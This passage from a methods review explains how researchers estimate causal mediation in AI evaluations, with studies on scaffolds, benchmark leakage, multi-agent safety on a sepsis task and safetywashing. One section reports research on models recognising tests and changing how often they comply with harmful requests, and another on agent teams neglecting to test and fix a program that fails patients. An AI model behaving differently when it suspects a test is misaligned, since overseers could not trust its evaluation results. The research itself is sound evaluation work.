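That condition may not hold. The added note may have made the workers more careful, and Gringras ran the new variant separately from the other two conditions. Seeing the options may also have helped models finish with a readable letter, which affects the results because unreadable answers count as unsafe. In the main experiment, 5.7% of Opus's multiple-choice answers were unreadable under map-reduce, compared with 0.3% of its direct answers. Any loss that remained after the fix could also have several causes. For these reasons, Gringras does not divide the map-reduce effect into a format part and a reasoning part.

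The pooled figure of 60% also combines very different results from different models. The 95% interval for the share recovered runs from 75% to 103% for Opus and from 4% to 67% for GPT-5.2. Llama 4 recovered none of its 7.5-point loss, but the interval for its change runs from −6 to +6 points, so the test could have missed a substantial recovery.

A small comparison using DeepSeek supports the view that hiding the question from the workers causes much of the accuracy loss. The map-reduce chain in LangChain, a toolkit for building agents, also gives the workers the original question. That chain lowered accuracy on 50 BBQ questions by 4 points, while Gringras's version lowered it by 28 points on the same questions. The two programs may also differ in other ways.

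Map-reduce also makes a model reason longer, which might explain the loss instead. To test this, Gringras kept the direct prompt and its options, and added only an instruction to reason step by step. The 200 questions came from TruthfulQA, BBQ and the factual-recall set. The table shows changes from a direct call, in points.

| Model | Step-by-step reasoning | Map-reduce |
|---|---|---|
| Gemini 3 Pro | +5.5 | −10.0 |
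| Opus 4.6 | +2.5 | −13.5 |
| Llama 4 | +1.2 | −5.5 |
| GPT-5.2 | +0.4 | −13.0 |
| DeepSeek V3.2 | −0.4 | −30.0 |

Longer reasoning alone did not reproduce the loss in any model. The two columns are not exactly comparable, because the first excludes unreadable answers and the second comes from a pilot with its own direct baseline. But at most 8 of the 200 answers in any first-column condition were unreadable, which is too few to explain the gaps.

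### Assigning exposure to a benchmark

Some intermediate steps between model version and score occur during training. For example, a newer model may score higher partly because its training data contained more of the benchmark. Outsiders rarely know what a model has seen, and leaked questions may be easier or more popular than the rest. In *LeakScale*, Singh (2026) avoided both problems by assigning models' exposure to benchmark questions during training.

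Singh generated 2,048 programming tasks, half in the database language SQL and half in Python. Each task has a missing value and four candidates to fill it, and a private registry determines which is correct. A model can't work out the answer through skill, so one that hasn't seen the registry should be right 25% of the time. For each model and language, Singh trained two adapters, which are small sets of weights added to an unchanged model. One adapter learned the registry entries for half of the tasks, and the other learned the rest. Every task has a result from an adapter that had seen its answer and another from one that hadn't, after similar amounts of training.

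The table shows how many points exposure added to accuracy. Singh also tested reworded tasks and restructured tasks, in which the tables and fields have new names.

| Model and language | Original task | Reworded | Restructured |
|---|---|---|---|
| Mistral 7B, SQL | +3.2 | +3.2 | +3.3 |
| Mistral 7B, Python | +7.2 | +7.5 | +2.8 |
| Gemma 4 31B, SQL | +10.7 | +10.3 | +5.6 |
| Gemma 4 31B, Python | +4.3 | +4.1 | +4.5 |

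All twelve 95% intervals exclude zero. Rewording hardly changed the benefit, so a developer can't make a leaked benchmark safe to use just by paraphrasing it. Restructuring reduced the benefit by about half in one case and by 61% in another, but made little difference in the other two.

These results show that exposure can raise a score, but not how much it has raised the score of any released model. Singh trained each adapter on every entry for its half 32 times in each of two formats, and chose how strongly the added weights counted. Different settings would probably have a different effect. Singh trained only one adapter for each half, so the intervals reflect variation between tasks but not between training runs. On a real benchmark, exposure can't help with questions that a model would have answered correctly anyway.

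The experiment covers only the second half of the causal path, from exposure to score. To estimate how much of a new model's improvement came through exposure, evaluators would also need to know how much more of the benchmark it had seen than the old model had.

### Supplying the answers to earlier steps

When a model fails a task with several steps, it may lack the skill for the last step or may have made a mistake earlier. Hu, Potetz and colleagues (2026), in *Where MLLMs Fail and Why*, separated these cases for models that handle images and video as well as text. They divided ten tasks into 46 subtasks and specified which depend on which. Twelve models then attempted the dependent subtasks with no help, with correct answers to the earlier subtasks in the prompt, or with wrong answers.

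| Kind of step | Accuracy with no help | Accuracy with correct earlier answers |
|---|---|---|
| Perception | 59% | 80% |
| Spatial | 56% | 67% |
| Temporal | 46% | 61% |
| Cognitive | 41% | 72% |

Without help, the models looked weakest at cognitive steps. Giving them the correct answers to earlier steps removed 54% of the errors on cognitive steps, which then ranked second-weakest. About three quarters of the errors on spatial and temporal steps remained. A developer who saw only the unaided results might work on reasoning when better perception would help more.

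Supplying a single earlier answer often produced most of the gain. In one task, it raised final accuracy from 27% to 65%, which removed (0.65 − 0.27) / (1 − 0.27) = 52% of the failures. On average, the most helpful single answer produced 84% of the gain from supplying all of them. Chance probably inflates this average somewhat, because Hu and colleagues identified the most helpful answer by its measured effect.

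The step whose answer helped most was rarely the one models answered least accurately. In tasks with many interdependent steps, supplying the most helpful answer gave 76% of the full gain, while supplying the answer to the least accurate step gave only 36%. An analyst who chose a step to fix based only on where models made errors would often have chosen the wrong one.

Giving the models wrong answers to earlier steps seems to have changed more than their information about those steps. All 12 models did worse with wrong answers on perception and spatial steps. But on cognitive steps, 10 of the 12 did better with wrong answers than with no help, perhaps because the answers showed them how to break the problem down. In long chains of planned actions, wrong answers eventually helped about as much as correct ones. Part of the benefit of correct answers on cognitive steps may therefore come from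 the structure they provide.

When a correct answer concerned a location, the researchers drew it on the image as a box or a path, but they supplied wrong answers only as text. In those cases, the comparison between correct and wrong answers includes the effect of the drawing.

### Recognising a test

The intermediate step can also occur inside the model. An artificial test environment may lead a model to recognise that it is being tested, which may change its behaviour. Its safety score may then not apply to real use. Nayan, Sampath Kumar and colleagues (2026), in *Evaluation Awareness Is Not One Capability*, studied this in 37 open-weight models with up to 32 billion parameters.

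Many of the models could tell tests from real use to some extent. The best model rated a random test transcript as more test-like than a random deployment transcript 71% of the time, compared with 82% for people. But format explained much of this ability. When the researchers used both benchmark-style and casual formats in both test and deployment contexts, the best score fell to 62%. Gemma 2 9B and Llama 3.1 8B fell from 68% and 64% to about chance, because they took almost anything in benchmark format to be a test. Recognition is therefore hard to study by observation, since format can also change a model's answers in other ways.

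Nayan and colleagues gave models the same request under different framings. In 2,587 matched pairs, a small DeepSeek reasoning model firmly refused 16.5% of requests framed as real and 10.7% of those framed as hypothetical. Ambiguous answers increased by about as much as refusals fell, while clear compliance hardly changed. With the hypothetical framing, mentions of evaluation in the model's reasoning rose from 1.7% to 3.9%, but mentions of the request being hypothetical rose much more, from 12.0% to 23.3%. A model might find a hypothetical request less harmful without suspecting a test, so this framing does not isolate the effect of recognizing a test.

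In a second experiment, 35 models received 200 harmful requests. On average, they complied with 18.0% of the original requests. Compliance fell to 12.2% when the prompt said that the situation was real, and to 13.2% when it said that a grader would assess the response. If these changes depended on whether the models thought they were being tested, the two statements should have had opposite effects. Extra text alone doesn't explain the drop, because an academic framing left compliance at 18.1%. Perhaps both statements made the request seem more serious.

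A prompt can't change whether a model recognises a test without also changing the text, so Nayan and colleagues also intervened inside Llama 3.1 8B. They calculated the average difference between the model's internal activity on test and deployment prompts, then added or subtracted this difference at three layers as the model ran. Shifting the activity towards "evaluation" made the model label every deployment prompt as a test and raised the success rate of harmful requests by 7.5 points. Shifting it towards "deployment" lowered the success rate by the same amount. Matched random changes had no such effect.

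This is good evidence that something in the added activity affects compliance, but it may not be recognition. Test and deployment prompts can also differ in format, tone and subject, and the average difference in activity may include all of these. An exploratory analysis of another model, Gemma 3 1B, split its internal activity into separate features. No single feature closely matched the direction that separated tests from deployment, and most of the features that differed strongly between the two represented formatting. The random changes show that an arbitrary push has little effect, but they don't rule out that a push towards, say, quiz-like text would affect compliance.

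There is some evidence that the internal signal reflects more than surface wording. A classifier trained on internal activity still separated test prompts from deployment prompts almost perfectly after rewrites that reduced Gemma 2 9B's own accuracy from 57.5% to 33.8%. However, the two kinds of intervention gave conflicting results on the effect of recognition. Pushing Llama's internal activity towards "evaluation" made it more compliant, whereas telling models about a grader made them less compliant on average. The first result comes from one model and the second from 35, so the models may differ, but one or both interventions may also have changed something besides recognition. All of these models are much weaker than current frontier systems, which may recognise tests more reliably and respond differently.

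### Checking the manipulation

Evaluators should first confirm that the manipulation changed the mediator. If it barely did, the eliminated effect will be close to zero even when the mediator matters. For answer options, they can count how many worker prompts contain them. For recognition, they can ask the model whether the conversation looks like a test, using a separate copy so that the question doesn't influence the behaviour they are measuring. Acharya and colleagues show that an imperfect manipulation generally makes the eliminated effect too small, but they assume that the manipulation never moves a belief in the wrong direction. A model that reads "this is a real situation" may become more suspicious, which would violate that assumption.

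Evaluators should also check whether the manipulation changed anything else. They can compare reply length, the share of unreadable answers and performance on harmless tasks with and without the manipulation. Nayan and colleagues recommend the comparison on harmless tasks for internal interventions, since an intervention that damages the model generally could also change how often it refuses.

A placebo manipulation imitates the real one without changing the mediator, so it should not change the outcome. For the answer options, evaluators could add the note to the worker prompts without the options. For recognition, they could add an irrelevant sentence, such as one stating the day of the week. Nayan and colleagues instead ran 120 harmless prompts in identical form under each condition, and compliance differed by less than one point. This shows that their software added little noise, but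 it does not rule out an effect from an extra sentence, because these prompts contained none.

The mildest chain in Gringras's prompt experiment is closer to a placebo, because it makes the extra calls without the strong instructions. It had little effect on BBQ, but it raised Llama 4's accuracy on TruthfulQA from 69.0% to 79.3%, compared with 87.7% under the most aggressive instructions. The mildest chain thus produced more than half of the gain, so the aggressive wording can't account for all of it in that case. Evaluators need to run the placebo for every model and benchmark they want to draw a conclusion about, with enough questions to show that any remaining effect is too small to matter.

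## Estimating indirect effects from observed intermediate behaviour

Evaluators can put answer options into a prompt, but they can't directly make an agent notice a problem or decide to fix it. They can only record whether it did, so estimating an indirect effect requires assumptions in place of the experiment they can't run.

### From regression to doubly robust estimates

The oldest method uses the regressions that Baron and Kenny published in 1986. Let T be 1 for strong elicitation and 0 for weak, M the mediator and Y the outcome:

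Y = α₁ + β₁T + ε₁

M = α₂ + β₂T + ε₂

Y = α₃ + β₃T + γM + ε₃

Each ε is the variation that the regression leaves unexplained. The total effect is β₁. Analysts can estimate the indirect effect as the product β₂ × γ or as the difference β₁ − β₃, which is how far the coefficient of T falls when M is added to the regression. The two estimates are identical in linear regressions on the same runs. Baron and Kenny also required a significant total effect. Imai, Keele and Yamamoto (2010), in *Identification, Inference and Sensitivity Analysis for Causal Mediation Effects*, show that this is unnecessary, because a direct effect in the opposite direction can cancel an indirect one.

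Both versions assume that the mediator has the same effect on the outcome under each treatment. In the invented example of competence and harm, competent work raised harm by 0.18 under weak elicitation and by 0.45 under strong elicitation, and the indirect effects were 0.054 and 0.135. With equal numbers of runs in each condition, the regression would combine the two slopes into 0.324 and give an indirect effect of 0.3 × 0.324 = 0.097, which matches neither. Adding a term κTM to the last equation fixes this by letting the mediator's effect differ between treatments. The indirect effect becomes β₂(γ + κt), where t is the elicitation held fixed, and this formula gives both correct values.

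Linear models also suit yes-or-no outcomes poorly, since they can predict probabilities below zero. The mediation formula works with any model. Analysts fit one model that predicts the mediator from elicitation strength and another that predicts the outcome from both. For each run, they draw one mediator value as if elicitation were weak and another as if it were strong, predict the outcome for each while holding elicitation fixed, and average the differences across runs. This allows interactions if the outcome model includes them, but both models must have the right form. Estimating the effect without assuming a form requires more data. In a simulation by Imai and colleagues with 50 cases, nominal 95% intervals for the indirect effect under the control condition contained the true value 92% of the time when the correct form was assumed and 82% when no form was assumed. With 500 cases, the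 figures were 95% and 92%.

Weighting needs no model of the outcome. To estimate harm under strong elicitation with the competence seen under weak elicitation, analysts reweight the strong runs so that competent runs are as common as under weak elicitation. Competent runs make up 60% of the strong runs and should make up 30%, so each gets a weight of 0.3/0.6 = 0.5, and the others get 0.7/0.4 = 1.75. The weighted harm rate is 0.6 × 0.5 × 0.50 + 0.4 × 1.75 × 0.05 = 0.185, the same value as before. Weighting allows any interaction but needs accurate probabilities, and it becomes unstable when some are close to zero, because a few runs then get most of the total weight. Analysts often drop such runs, which can discard much of the data. In one simulated scenario in *Testing Full Mediation of Treatment Effects and the Identifiability of Causal Mechanisms*, Huber, Kloiber and Lafférs (2026) kept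 only about 1,900 of 4,000 observations.

Doubly robust estimators use weights to correct the errors of an outcome model. Suppose the model wrongly puts harm from competent work under strong elicitation at 0.40 instead of 0.50. The model alone would give an estimate of 0.7 × 0.05 + 0.3 × 0.40 = 0.155. But harm from competent work in the strong runs is 0.10 higher than predicted, and the weighted average of these errors is 0.6 × 0.5 × 0.10 = 0.03. Adding it brings the estimate back to 0.185. If the outcome model is right, its errors average zero, so wrong weights do not bias the estimate. When the scaffold is randomly assigned, only the outcome model or the weights must be right, not both. Analysts can fit both with machine learning if they use cross-fitting, which means fitting on one part of the data, applying the results to another part and then swapping the parts.

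These refinements deal with the form of the models. All of these methods still give biased estimates if something unmeasured affects both the mediator and the outcome.

### Sequential ignorability

Imai and colleagues prove that the data determine the natural direct and indirect effects under an assumption called sequential ignorability, which has two conditions:

Treatment: {Y(t′, m), M(t)} ⊥ T | X = x

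Mediator: Y(t′, m) ⊥ M(t) | T = t, X = x

Here ⊥ means "is statistically independent of", and X stands for characteristics fixed before the treatment, such as the task and the model version. The conditions must hold for both values of t and t′, every mediator value m and every x. Each treatment and each mediator value must also have some chance of occurring at every x.

The treatment condition means that the choice of scaffold is unrelated to how a run would have turned out, which evaluators guarantee by assigning the scaffold at random. The mediator condition means that, among runs with the same scaffold and the same X, the mediator is as good as random. Randomizing the scaffold does not ensure this. Because t and t′ can differ, the mediator condition also includes the cross-world independence that natural effects require.

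The mediator condition fails if the mediator and the outcome have an unrecorded common cause that precedes the treatment. For example, some tasks may be hard in a way nobody recorded, so that agents both do them badly and run out of time to check their work. The scaffold can also create a common cause. If it fills the model's memory with messages, the agent may both write worse code and fail to test it. Recording the number of messages would not be enough to identify the natural effects, because adjusting for a consequence of the treatment requires a further assumption, such as no interaction between treatment and mediator.

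The mediator condition can't be tested from the data. Imai and colleagues show that without this condition, even the simple linear model is compatible with an indirect effect of any size and either sign.

### Why a team of agents was less safe than one

*Aligning AI Teams* (Srinivasan, Matthews and colleagues, 2026) depends on this condition. It investigates why teams of Claude agents often behave less safely than a single Claude agent. In the main task, agents build a program that decides which intensive-care patients to treat for sepsis, a life-threatening reaction to infection. The program should catch at least 95% of cases and keep the average cost below $1,000 per patient. It can't do both on the test data, so the agents must choose which goal to favour. The safety score is the share of sepsis cases that the program catches.

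In the basic team, a manager agent divided the work among eight coders, each responsible for one module. Other teams had a group chat, a safety lead (a coder with authority to change any file), a safety document written by the manager, or both the lead and the document.

Srinivasan and colleagues suspected diffusion of responsibility, in which each agent works only on its own module and none takes responsibility for the whole program. For each run, they recorded whether any agent tested the complete program on real data, discovered that it was failing patients, and tried to fix it. They applied the difference method to 1,054 runs across five models and six configurations.

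| Configuration | Gain in safety score over the basic team | Gain after adding the three behaviours | Share "mediated" |
|---|---|---|---|
| Single agent | 0.241 | 0.039 | 84% |
| Group chat | 0.125 | 0.032 | 74% |
| Safety lead | 0.264 | 0.064 | 76% |
| Safety document | 0.152 | 0.144 | 6% |
| Lead and document | 0.318 | 0.120 | 62% |

For the single agent, adding testing alone reduced the gain to 0.184, adding discovery reduced it to 0.168, and adding fixing reduced it to 0.039. The reduction attributed to each behaviour depends on the order in which the behaviours are added.

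The researchers assigned the configurations at random, so the gains over the basic team are causal effects. They did not assign the behaviours, so, as they state, the mediated shares are not causal. One plausible hidden common cause is an agent's tendency to favour safety when it conflicts with cost. An agent with this tendency will probably keep working after it sees missed cases, and will also set the program to treat more patients. Its score could therefore be high even if the attempted fix achieved little.

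The regression coefficients also suggest a problem, because discovering harm is associated with a score 0.176 lower when testing and fixing are held constant. This is probably because a poor draft both gives the agents more harm to discover and leads to a worse final program, not because discovery hurts patients.

The labels may also be biased, because Claude Sonnet 4.6 was given each run's final results before it labelled the transcript. It had to support every positive label with a verbatim quotation and mark unclear cases as negative, which makes invented behaviour less likely. But it could still label an ambiguous edit as a fix because the run had gone well, which would inflate the mediated share. Relabelling a sample of runs with the results hidden would show how much this matters. Random labelling errors would usually reduce the mediated share, as with any noisy mediator.

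The pooled regression also gives testing, discovery and fixing the same effects in every model and configuration. Separate regressions for each model produce mediated shares from −270% to 149%. The lowest comes from Opus 4.6 with a group chat, where the total effect was only −0.028, so dividing by it means little. The amounts for the single agent are more informative:

| Model | Gain over the basic team | Gain after adding the behaviours | Difference |
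|---|---|---|---|
| Mythos Preview | 0.595 | 0.122 | 0.473 |
| Opus 4.7 | 0.357 | 0.156 | 0.201 |
| Opus 4.6 | 0.348 | −0.064 | 0.412 |
| Opus 4.1 | 0.047 | 0.008 | 0.039 |
| Sonnet 4.6 | 0.009 | −0.123 | 0.132 |

The difference is positive in all five models, which supports the researchers' explanation, but its size varies about twelvefold. The remainder in the pooled analysis is small (0.039) partly because positive and negative remainders cancel.

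The estimates are also less precise than would be expected from 1,054 runs. The standard errors treat each combination of model and configuration as one cluster, which gives 30 clusters in total and five for each configuration. Standard errors from so few clusters tend to be too small, so the 95% interval for the single agent's indirect effect, 0.108 to 0.295, is probably too narrow as a guide to other models.

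The result was quite different on a second task, in which agents built a news recommender that should attract many views but avoid misinformation, two goals that again conflict. Over 1,079 runs, the single agent scored 0.124 higher than the basic team, and controlling for the three behaviours reduced the gap only to 0.104, a mediated share of 16%. No configuration had a significant indirect effect after correction for multiple comparisons. Noise doesn't explain the low share, because even the upper end of the interval for the single agent's indirect effect (0.003 to 0.044) is only 35% of the gap. Basic teams discovered harm in about 7% of these runs, compared with 27% on the sepsis task.

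The experimental comparisons remain sound. On the sepsis task, a safety lead raised the average score by 26 points, and a safety lead combined with a safety document raised it by 32. Telling every coder to take responsibility for the whole system did not reliably close the gap, which suggests that making one person responsible matters more than a general reminder. On the recommender task, however, a safety lead alone raised the average score by only 1.5 points.

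The safety document's 6% is also more reliable than the single agent's 84%. The document hardly changed how often agents tested or discovered harm, so the product β₂ × γ stays small even if a hidden common cause biases the estimate of γ. The document probably works by making the coders more cautious within their own modules, as Srinivasan and colleagues infer. They could test the role of discovery directly by using software to run the finished program in a random half of team runs and send the results to every coder.

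### How strong a hidden cause would have to be

In a sensitivity analysis, researchers calculate how far their assumptions would have to fail before the conclusion changed. Imai and colleagues use the correlation between ε₂ and ε₃, which they call ρ. Sequential ignorability implies that ρ is zero. A hidden cause that raises both the mediator and the outcome makes it positive. For a given ρ, the indirect effect is

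(β₂σ₁/σ₂) × [ρ̃ − ρ√((1 − ρ̃²)/(1 − ρ²))]

where σ₁ and σ₂ are the standard deviations of ε₁ and ε₂, and ρ̃ is the correlation between them. Researchers can measure ρ̃, since it is simply the correlation between mediator and outcome among cases with the same treatment. The indirect effect is zero when ρ equals ρ̃, which means that the hidden cause accounts for the whole of that correlation.

In the published figures for the sepsis task, model and configuration explain 21.0% of the variance in safety scores, and adding the three behaviours raises this to 35.9%. For a rough calculation, we can treat the behaviours as a single index, weighted by their regression coefficients. The index explains (0.359 − 0.210)/(1 − 0.210) = 18.9% of the remaining variance, so ρ̃ = √0.189 = 0.43.

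| Assumed ρ | Indirect effect for the single agent | Share of the 0.241 gap |
|---|---|---|
| 0 | 0.202 | 84% |
| 0.1 | 0.160 | 66% |
| 0.2 | 0.116 | 48% |
| 0.3 | 0.070 | 29% |
| 0.43 | 0 | 0% |

Researchers can judge whether such values are plausible by expressing ρ in terms of variance. Its square equals the share of leftover variance in the mediator that the hidden cause explains, times the corresponding share for the outcome. To erase the indirect effect, a hidden cause would have to explain 43% of the leftover variance in both, or 30% in one and 63% in the other. For comparison, the configuration explains about 16% of the variance in scores that remains after accounting for the model. A hidden cause of roughly that strength, explaining 20% of the leftover variance in both the index and the score, would reduce the mediated share to 48%. We can therefore be fairly confident that the behaviours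 explain some of the sepsis gap, but much less confident that they explain most of it. The table ignores sampling error and differences between models, which add to the uncertainty.

Whether a hidden cause could explain an indirect effect depends on its direction as well as its strength. Imai and colleagues reanalysed an experiment in which 136 students watched one of two news reports about a Ku Klux Klan rally. Presenting the rally as a threat to public order seemed to lower tolerance for the Klan by making students care more about order. The estimated indirect effect would be zero if ρ were −0.68. The most obvious hidden cause, conservative ideology, would probably increase both concern for order and tolerance for the Klan. That would make ρ positive, so ideology could not explain the finding.

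On the sepsis task, ρ could plausibly be positive or negative. A leaning towards safety would make ρ positive and put the true share below 84%. A poor first draft would prompt more attempted fixes while lowering the final score, which would make ρ negative and put the true share above 84%.

This method covers only hidden causes that precede the treatment. All runs with the same model and configuration start from the same task and data, so any differences between them arise during the run. The method can handle chance events that would have happened under any configuration well enough, but not an agent's leaning towards safety if working in a team weakens it.

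*Interpretable sensitivity analysis for the Baron–Kenny approach to mediation with unmeasured confounding* (Zhang and Ding, 2022) allows for several mediators, and for hidden causes that affect the treatment as well as the mediator and outcome. Its "robustness value" is the smallest share of variance such that a hidden cause explaining no more than that share of the treatment, mediator and outcome could erase the effect. With a randomised configuration and the single index, the formula the paper builds on gives about 0.38 for the sepsis result. This is slightly below 0.43 because Zhang and Ding measure the hidden cause's share of the outcome after removing what the observed mediator explains.

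*Sensitivity analysis for unobserved confounding of direct and indirect effects* (2017) also covers non-randomised treatments, using correlations between the unexplained parts of the treatment, mediator and outcome. *Sharp sensitivity bounds for mediation under unmeasured mediator-outcome confounding* (2016) avoids assumptions about the form of the models. It describes the unmeasured confounder with only two numbers and gives the conditions the confounder must meet to explain away a direct effect.

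### Testing whether the mediator explains everything

Srinivasan and colleagues report that the gap between single agents and teams is no longer statistically significant once the three behaviours enter the regression. Huber and colleagues explain why it is generally invalid to infer full mediation (no direct effect of the treatment) from such a result, as researchers often do. If a hidden cause affects both the mediator and the outcome, the mediator is a collider between that cause and the treatment. Adjusting for the mediator then creates a false association between the hidden cause and the treatment, which can hide a real direct effect or make one appear where none exists.

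Huber and colleagues show that the same comparison can test two claims together: that the treatment has no direct effect on the outcome, and that no hidden cause affects both the mediator and the outcome. If the treatment is random and changes the mediator, then, barring exact cancellations, treatment and outcome are independent among cases with the same mediator and characteristics only if both claims are true. A rejection means that at least one claim is false, but doesn't show which. The test checks only the outcomes that go with the mediator values each case actually had, though they think it unlikely that violations would occur only in the others.

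The test can't detect hidden causes shared by the treatment and the mediator. In simulations where such a cause was the only violation, the test rejected just 3% to 4% of the time. Without random assignment, passing the test therefore supports full mediation but doesn't establish the size of the indirect effect.

Passing the test also means little in a small study. In simulations, it detected a modest direct effect 53% of the time with 1,000 observations and every time with 4,000. Both experiments that Huber and colleagues reanalysed failed the test. One gave therapy to depressed mothers in Pakistan, and the researchers tested whether better family support explained the women's greater control over money seven years later. The other corrected Saudi men's beliefs about how many of their peers supported women working. Either sign-ups for a job-matching service did not fully explain the rise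 in job applications by the men's wives, or something else influenced both sign-ups and applications.

On the sepsis task, the comparison between single agents and basic teams uses 395 runs, so the non-significant remaining effect of 0.039 is weak evidence of full mediation. Across all six configurations, the safety document and the combined intervention still had significant gains after the three behaviours were added to the regression. This suggests that those behaviours are not the only route to the gains, that hidden causes distort the comparison, or both.

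### Showing only that the treatment moves the mediator

Many researchers avoid these assumptions by reporting only that the treatment changed the mediator, which Blackwell and colleagues call an intermediate outcome test. This shortcut is far more common than formal mediation analysis, which appeared in only 16 of the 161 papers in their review that tested for causal mechanisms. Blackwell and colleagues show that, with random assignment alone, the test can neither establish a mechanism nor rule one out.

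Bounds are the lowest and highest indirect effects compatible with the data. In the worked example, strong elicitation raises competent completion by 30 percentage points, but without further assumptions, the indirect effect under strong elicitation could be anywhere from −0.60 to 0.32. Assuming sequential ignorability narrows this range to a single estimate of 0.135.

The bounds narrow under monotonicity, the assumption that the treatment never moves the mediator in the wrong direction. The indirect effect then can't be larger in size than the average change in the mediator, so finding no average change does rule out the mediator as a mechanism. In the worked example, the bounds become −0.30 to 0.30, so the indirect effect could still be positive or negative. Even knowing that competence increases harm on average would not determine the sign, because the indirect effect depends on the tasks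 where elicitation changes competence, and those tasks may be unusual.

Two political experiments show how uninformative bounds on an indirect effect can be. A museum tour about Chile's dictatorship raised the share of students reporting strong negative emotions by 46 percentage points and support for democratic institutions by 15. The indirect effect through emotion could be anywhere from −0.22 to 0.80, and the bounds still included zero under monotonicity. In the other experiment, reading and summarising a story about a member of an outgroup raised concern for that group by 4 points and reduced prejudice by 3. The bounds on the indirect effect through concern ran from −0.39 to 0.50, or from −0.05 to 0.04 under monotonicity. But monotonicity appeared to be false in this experiment, since the estimated effect on concern was negative in some subgroups.

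In the recommender task, teams of AI agents also tended to test less, discover less harm and leave more of it unfixed than single agents did. The regression attributed only 16% of the safety gap to these three behaviours, although a researcher who looked only at their rates might have concluded that diffusion of responsibility explained the gap.

Evaluators can check monotonicity more directly than political scientists can, by running the same tasks several times with and without a scaffold and looking for tasks on which the mediator changes in the opposite direction to the one assumed. They may well find some, since map-reduce changed many individual results in Gringras's control set but barely changed the average.

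## Comparing released models without an experiment

The methods described so far require evaluators to set up their own runs. Many researchers have only a table of published scores, with a row for each released model and a column for each benchmark, and want to use it to learn whether more capable models are safer. The table can show whether capability and safety scores rise together, but not why, because developers decided how to build each model and which models to release.

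### What else differs between released models

Several things can move a model's capability and safety scores together. One is the base model, the general-purpose model that a developer trains further to make a finished product. It fixes the size, the architecture and most of the training data, so models built on the same base tend to have similar scores. Another is the developer, since a rich company can pay for both a larger training run and a larger safety team. Later models benefit from better training methods, and their developers have had longer to study the published safety tests. Safety training may teach a model to follow instructions as well as to refuse harmful requests, and following instructions also helps on capability benchmarks. A model may also have been trained on questions like those in the tests. Singh assigned that exposure at random, but among released models it depends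 on the developer and the date.

Researchers can adjust only for differences they can observe. König and colleagues note that companies routinely keep the size of proprietary models secret, and that even developers who publish a model's weights often don't disclose its mix of training data. Researchers can partly correct for differences in test exposure by fine-tuning every model on the same task-related data before comparing them. But König and colleagues warn that the comparison then measures how well each model adapts to the test, rather than what its original training achieved.

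An invented example shows how misleading an unadjusted comparison can be. Three developers have each released three models:

| Developer | Capability scores | Safety scores |
|---|---|---|
| A | 30, 40, 50 | 60, 57, 54 |
| B | 50, 60, 70 | 75, 72, 69 |
| C | 70, 80, 90 | 90, 87, 84 |

Across all nine models, capability and safety correlate at +0.79, and a regression line predicts 5.4 more points of safety for every ten more points of capability. Within each developer, however, ten more points of capability are associated with three fewer points of safety. The positive correlation comes entirely from differences between the developers. C's models average 40 points higher than A's on capability and 30 points higher on safety, perhaps because C has more money to spend on both.

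Comparing models from the same developer removes the influence of anything those models share, but not of anything that changes from one model to the next. If all three companies made their newer models refuse less because customers had complained, the loss of three points could come from that decision rather than from capability. The effect of capability on safety might also differ between developers, in which case the average effect might not match the effect for any one of them.

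### When a safety gate decides which models appear

Suppose developers build 100 models, of which 50 are highly capable. Half the models in each group have strong safeguards, so capability and safeguards are unrelated. The developers then refuse to release any highly capable model with weak safeguards, which removes 25 models. All 25 remaining highly capable models have strong safeguards, compared with 25 of the 50 less capable ones. An analyst who sees only the released models would find that highly capable models are twice as likely to have strong safeguards.

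Release is a collider here, because both capability and safeguards affect it. Adding the developer or release date to a regression would not correct the false association, since it comes from 25 models missing from the data. The developers could correct it by publishing scores for the models they withheld.

Developers also choose which scores to publish. König and colleagues cite evidence that some labs test many variants of a model privately and publish only the best score. If ten variants are equally good and their scores vary by chance with a standard deviation of 2 points, the best score will be about 3 points too high on average. This makes the training methods of companies that can afford such testing look better than they are.

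### Correlations between safety and capability in 2024

*Safetywashing* (Ren, Basart and colleagues, 2024) measured how closely safety benchmarks follow general capability in 27 base models and 26 chat models from the period of Llama 2 and Llama 3. It converted the results of twelve capability benchmarks to a common scale, then used principal component analysis to find the weighted sum of those results that varies most between models. This sum served as the capability score, and among the chat models it accounted for 70.8% of the variance in the twelve benchmarks.

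They then ranked the chat models by capability score and by each safety benchmark, and calculated the correlation between the rankings. They did the same with training compute for the 21 chat models that had a compute estimate. In every row of this table, a higher benchmark score means a safer model.

| Benchmark | What it tests | Correlation with capability | Correlation with compute |
|---|---|---|---|
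| QuALITY | Understanding of long texts | 0.89 | 0.92 |
| ETHICS | Knowledge of moral norms | 0.82 | 0.82 |
| TruthfulQA | Avoiding common misconceptions | 0.81 | 0.83 |
| MT-Bench | Quality of conversation | 0.79 | 0.80 |
| Discrim-Eval | Equal treatment in decisions | 0.33 | 0.34 |
| Human Jailbreaks | Resistance to jailbreak prompts | −0.31 | −0.15 |
| BBQ, answer not in the passage | Avoiding stereotypes | −0.37 | −0.18 |
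| Sycophancy | Not echoing the user's view | −0.67 | −0.67 |
| WMDP biosecurity | Lack of hazardous knowledge | −0.88 | −0.91 |

The table includes QuALITY because researchers have used it to study how people might supervise models that know more than they do. For comparison, the capability benchmarks had an average correlation of 0.675 with one another, so several of the safety benchmarks correlate with general capability at least as strongly as an ordinary capability test does.

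Ren and colleagues concluded that scores on around half of the safety benchmarks often reflect general capability and training compute. A company could then train a larger model and advertise its better scores as progress on safety. They call this safetywashing. They recommend that benchmark builders report how strongly their safety benchmarks correlate with capability, and that developers not claim a safety improvement based on a highly correlated test. They also stress that more capable models are not safer overall, because hazardous knowledge grows too.

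The correlations are imprecise. If the 26 chat models were independent, a correlation of −0.37 would have a 95% interval from about −0.66 to +0.02. Several models come from the same families, so the real uncertainty is greater. The models are also much weaker than current ones, and a benchmark's correlation can change once most models score near the top. The study is good evidence that researchers should check what a safety benchmark measures, but much weaker evidence for another of its conclusions, that alignment theory is a counterproductive guide to safety research.

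### One correlation, several diagrams

A high correlation between capability and a safety score is compatible with at least three causal diagrams:

- capability → behaviour → safety score
- capability ← training compute → behaviour → safety score
- capability → safety score, with no change in behaviour

The three explanations imply different results when a developer makes a model more capable without extra compute. If capability improves behaviour, the model will become safer. If compute is a common cause of capability and safe behaviour, the model will be no safer. If the test measures capability, the score will rise but the model's behaviour won't change. The correlations with compute don't help to distinguish these explanations, because compute raises capability and would therefore correlate with the safety score under all three.

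Ren and colleagues treat a high correlation with capability as a sign that a benchmark probably measures capability. If a benchmark captures a real safety property but still correlates highly with capability, they advise researchers to work on other problems, because more capable models will probably have the property anyway. That advice makes sense only if behaviour improves along with the score, and researchers can't tell from the correlation alone whether it does.

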